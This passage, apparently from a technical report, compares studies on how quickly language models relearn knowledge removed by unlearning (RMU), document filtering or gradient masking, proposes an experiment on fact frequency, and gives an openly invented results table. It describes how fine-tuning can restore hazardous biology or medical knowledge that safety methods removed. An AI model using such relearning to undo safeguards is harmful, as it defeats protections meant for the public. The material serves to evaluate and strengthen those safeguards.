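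Shilov and colleagues compared filtering with Selective Gradient Masking, which confines a subject to parameters that the developer later deletes. They then trained their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia models on a mixture of biology and other articles until each predicted biology as well as an ordinary model. Models that had undergone unlearning with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology, compared with 85 million after the biology-only filter and 92 million after either the stricter filter or masking.

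Masking's result may be partly due to the masked model's slightly weaker general ability. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with less-trained filtered models that had the same general loss, its recovery curve ended up matching that of the biology-only filter.

Glarou and Jaggi obtained far smaller numbers. Their filtered model with about 1 billion parameters needed 0.10 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model. A model trained with their suppression method needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. This ratio was 3 at 113 million parameters and grew with model size.

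| Study | Parameters | Text for relearning | Definition of recovery | After RMU | After document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Wikipedia, half of it biology | Unfiltered model's loss on biology articles | 13 million tokens | 85–92 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medical papers | Unfiltered model's loss on medical papers | 0.15 million (RMU added to a filtered model) | 0.10 million |
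| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Hazard-related papers | Score on a biology exam | Not tested | Still resistant at 305 million |

These figures cannot be compared across studies. Filtering appears 850 times as durable in Shilov and colleagues' experiment as in Glarou and Jaggi's, but the two studies measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, so it probably predicted medical papers poorly. A filtered model could match its loss partly by learning the style of such papers. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the unfiltered model had trained on the same kind of article used in the test, so the filtered model had a lower loss to match. Glarou and Jaggi also chose the learning rate that gave each model the fastest recovery.

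Dividing by the number of pretraining tokens does not fix the problem. The 85 million tokens are about 2.3 percent of the 3.7 billion that Shilov and colleagues used to train their models, while 0.10 million is about 0.0005 percent of the roughly 20 billion in the other study.

Even the ranking of methods can change between experiments. RMU did much worse than filtering in the Wikipedia experiment but slightly better in Glarou and Jaggi's, because they applied it to a model they had already filtered. Rathi and Radford, who also removed medical knowledge, found that 1.8-billion-parameter models needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover it after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as many after token removal. A developer should therefore compare methods on the same model with the same relearning text, and report each result relative to a reference.

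### Relearning speed and the number of exposures

No published study appears to measure how relearning speed depends on how often a fact appeared in the original training data. Krishnan and colleagues compared frequent and rare facts after unlearning but did not retrain the models to see which facts returned faster.

Zhou's study comes closest to testing whether removed knowledge stays removed. It used 576 invented facts and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. One version of the model learned the facts, such as which element was associated with an invented name. A control version saw the name and the element in separate sentences but never the link between them. Zhou then trained both versions on about 3,000 other facts, which made the first version partly forget the original ones, and then taught the original facts to both. Facts that the model had once learned took about 18 percent fewer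 updates to reach the target than facts it had never been taught.

A third version had learned a wrong answer to the same question, and it relearned no faster than the control. The advantage therefore seems to come from the fact itself, not from practice with the question. But Zhou only compared facts that had been learned with facts that had not, without varying the number of exposures, and the forgetting came from further training rather than an unlearning method.

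An experiment to measure the effect would start like Hubble, with invented facts that each appear in the pretraining data a randomly assigned number of times, such as 0, 4, 16, 64, 256 or 1,024. Within each group of facts repeated equally often, half would have one fixed wording and half would have varied wordings, to separate repetition from variety. The copies would be spaced evenly through training so that late copies did not distort the results. The researchers would discard groups that the model never learned, since there would be nothing to remove.

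They would then unlearn each remaining group in a separate copy of the model, until the right answers were about as improbable as those for the facts with no exposures. Next, they would teach the facts again, using the same number of facts and training steps for every group. If *T*(*n*) is the number of steps needed to relearn facts with *n* exposures, the result for each group would be

savings(*n*) = 1 − *T*(*n*) / *T*(0).

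A curve that rises with *n* would mean that repetition leaves traces that unlearning does not remove. A flat curve near zero would mean that frequent facts are harder to suppress but no easier to bring back once suppressed. Running the experiment with several unlearning methods, at least two model sizes and several random starting values would show how general the result is.

### Reporting results by frequency group

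Until such results exist, a developer should assume that the most repeated facts may return first, and report results for those facts separately. The table shows invented results for a forget set of 1,000 facts. Each percentage is the share of facts the model can state, and the related text contains none of the tested facts.

| Exposures in pretraining | Number of facts | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After unrelated text | After related text | Reference after related text |
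|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 800 | 40% | 2% | 2% | 4% | 3% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 150 | 75% | 2% | 5% | 12% | 3% |
| Over 100,000 | 50 | 98% | 3% | 30% | 84% | 4% |
| All facts | 1,000 | 48% | 2% | 4% | 9% | 3% |

The model regained 42 of the 50 most repeated facts after related training, and 15 of them after training on unrelated text alone. The bottom row shows that the share of all facts the model could state fell from 48 percent to 9 percent, even after related training. This average hides the recovery because rare facts make up four fifths of the set, and the model did not know most of them to begin with.

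A score of 84 percent on 50 facts has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the developer should test more of the frequent facts if possible. The report should give the average probability of the right answer in each group, the number of tokens each group took to recover, and the model's general ability at each stage. The developer should set the pass mark for the worst group, with a stricter limit for any fact that would be dangerous on its own.
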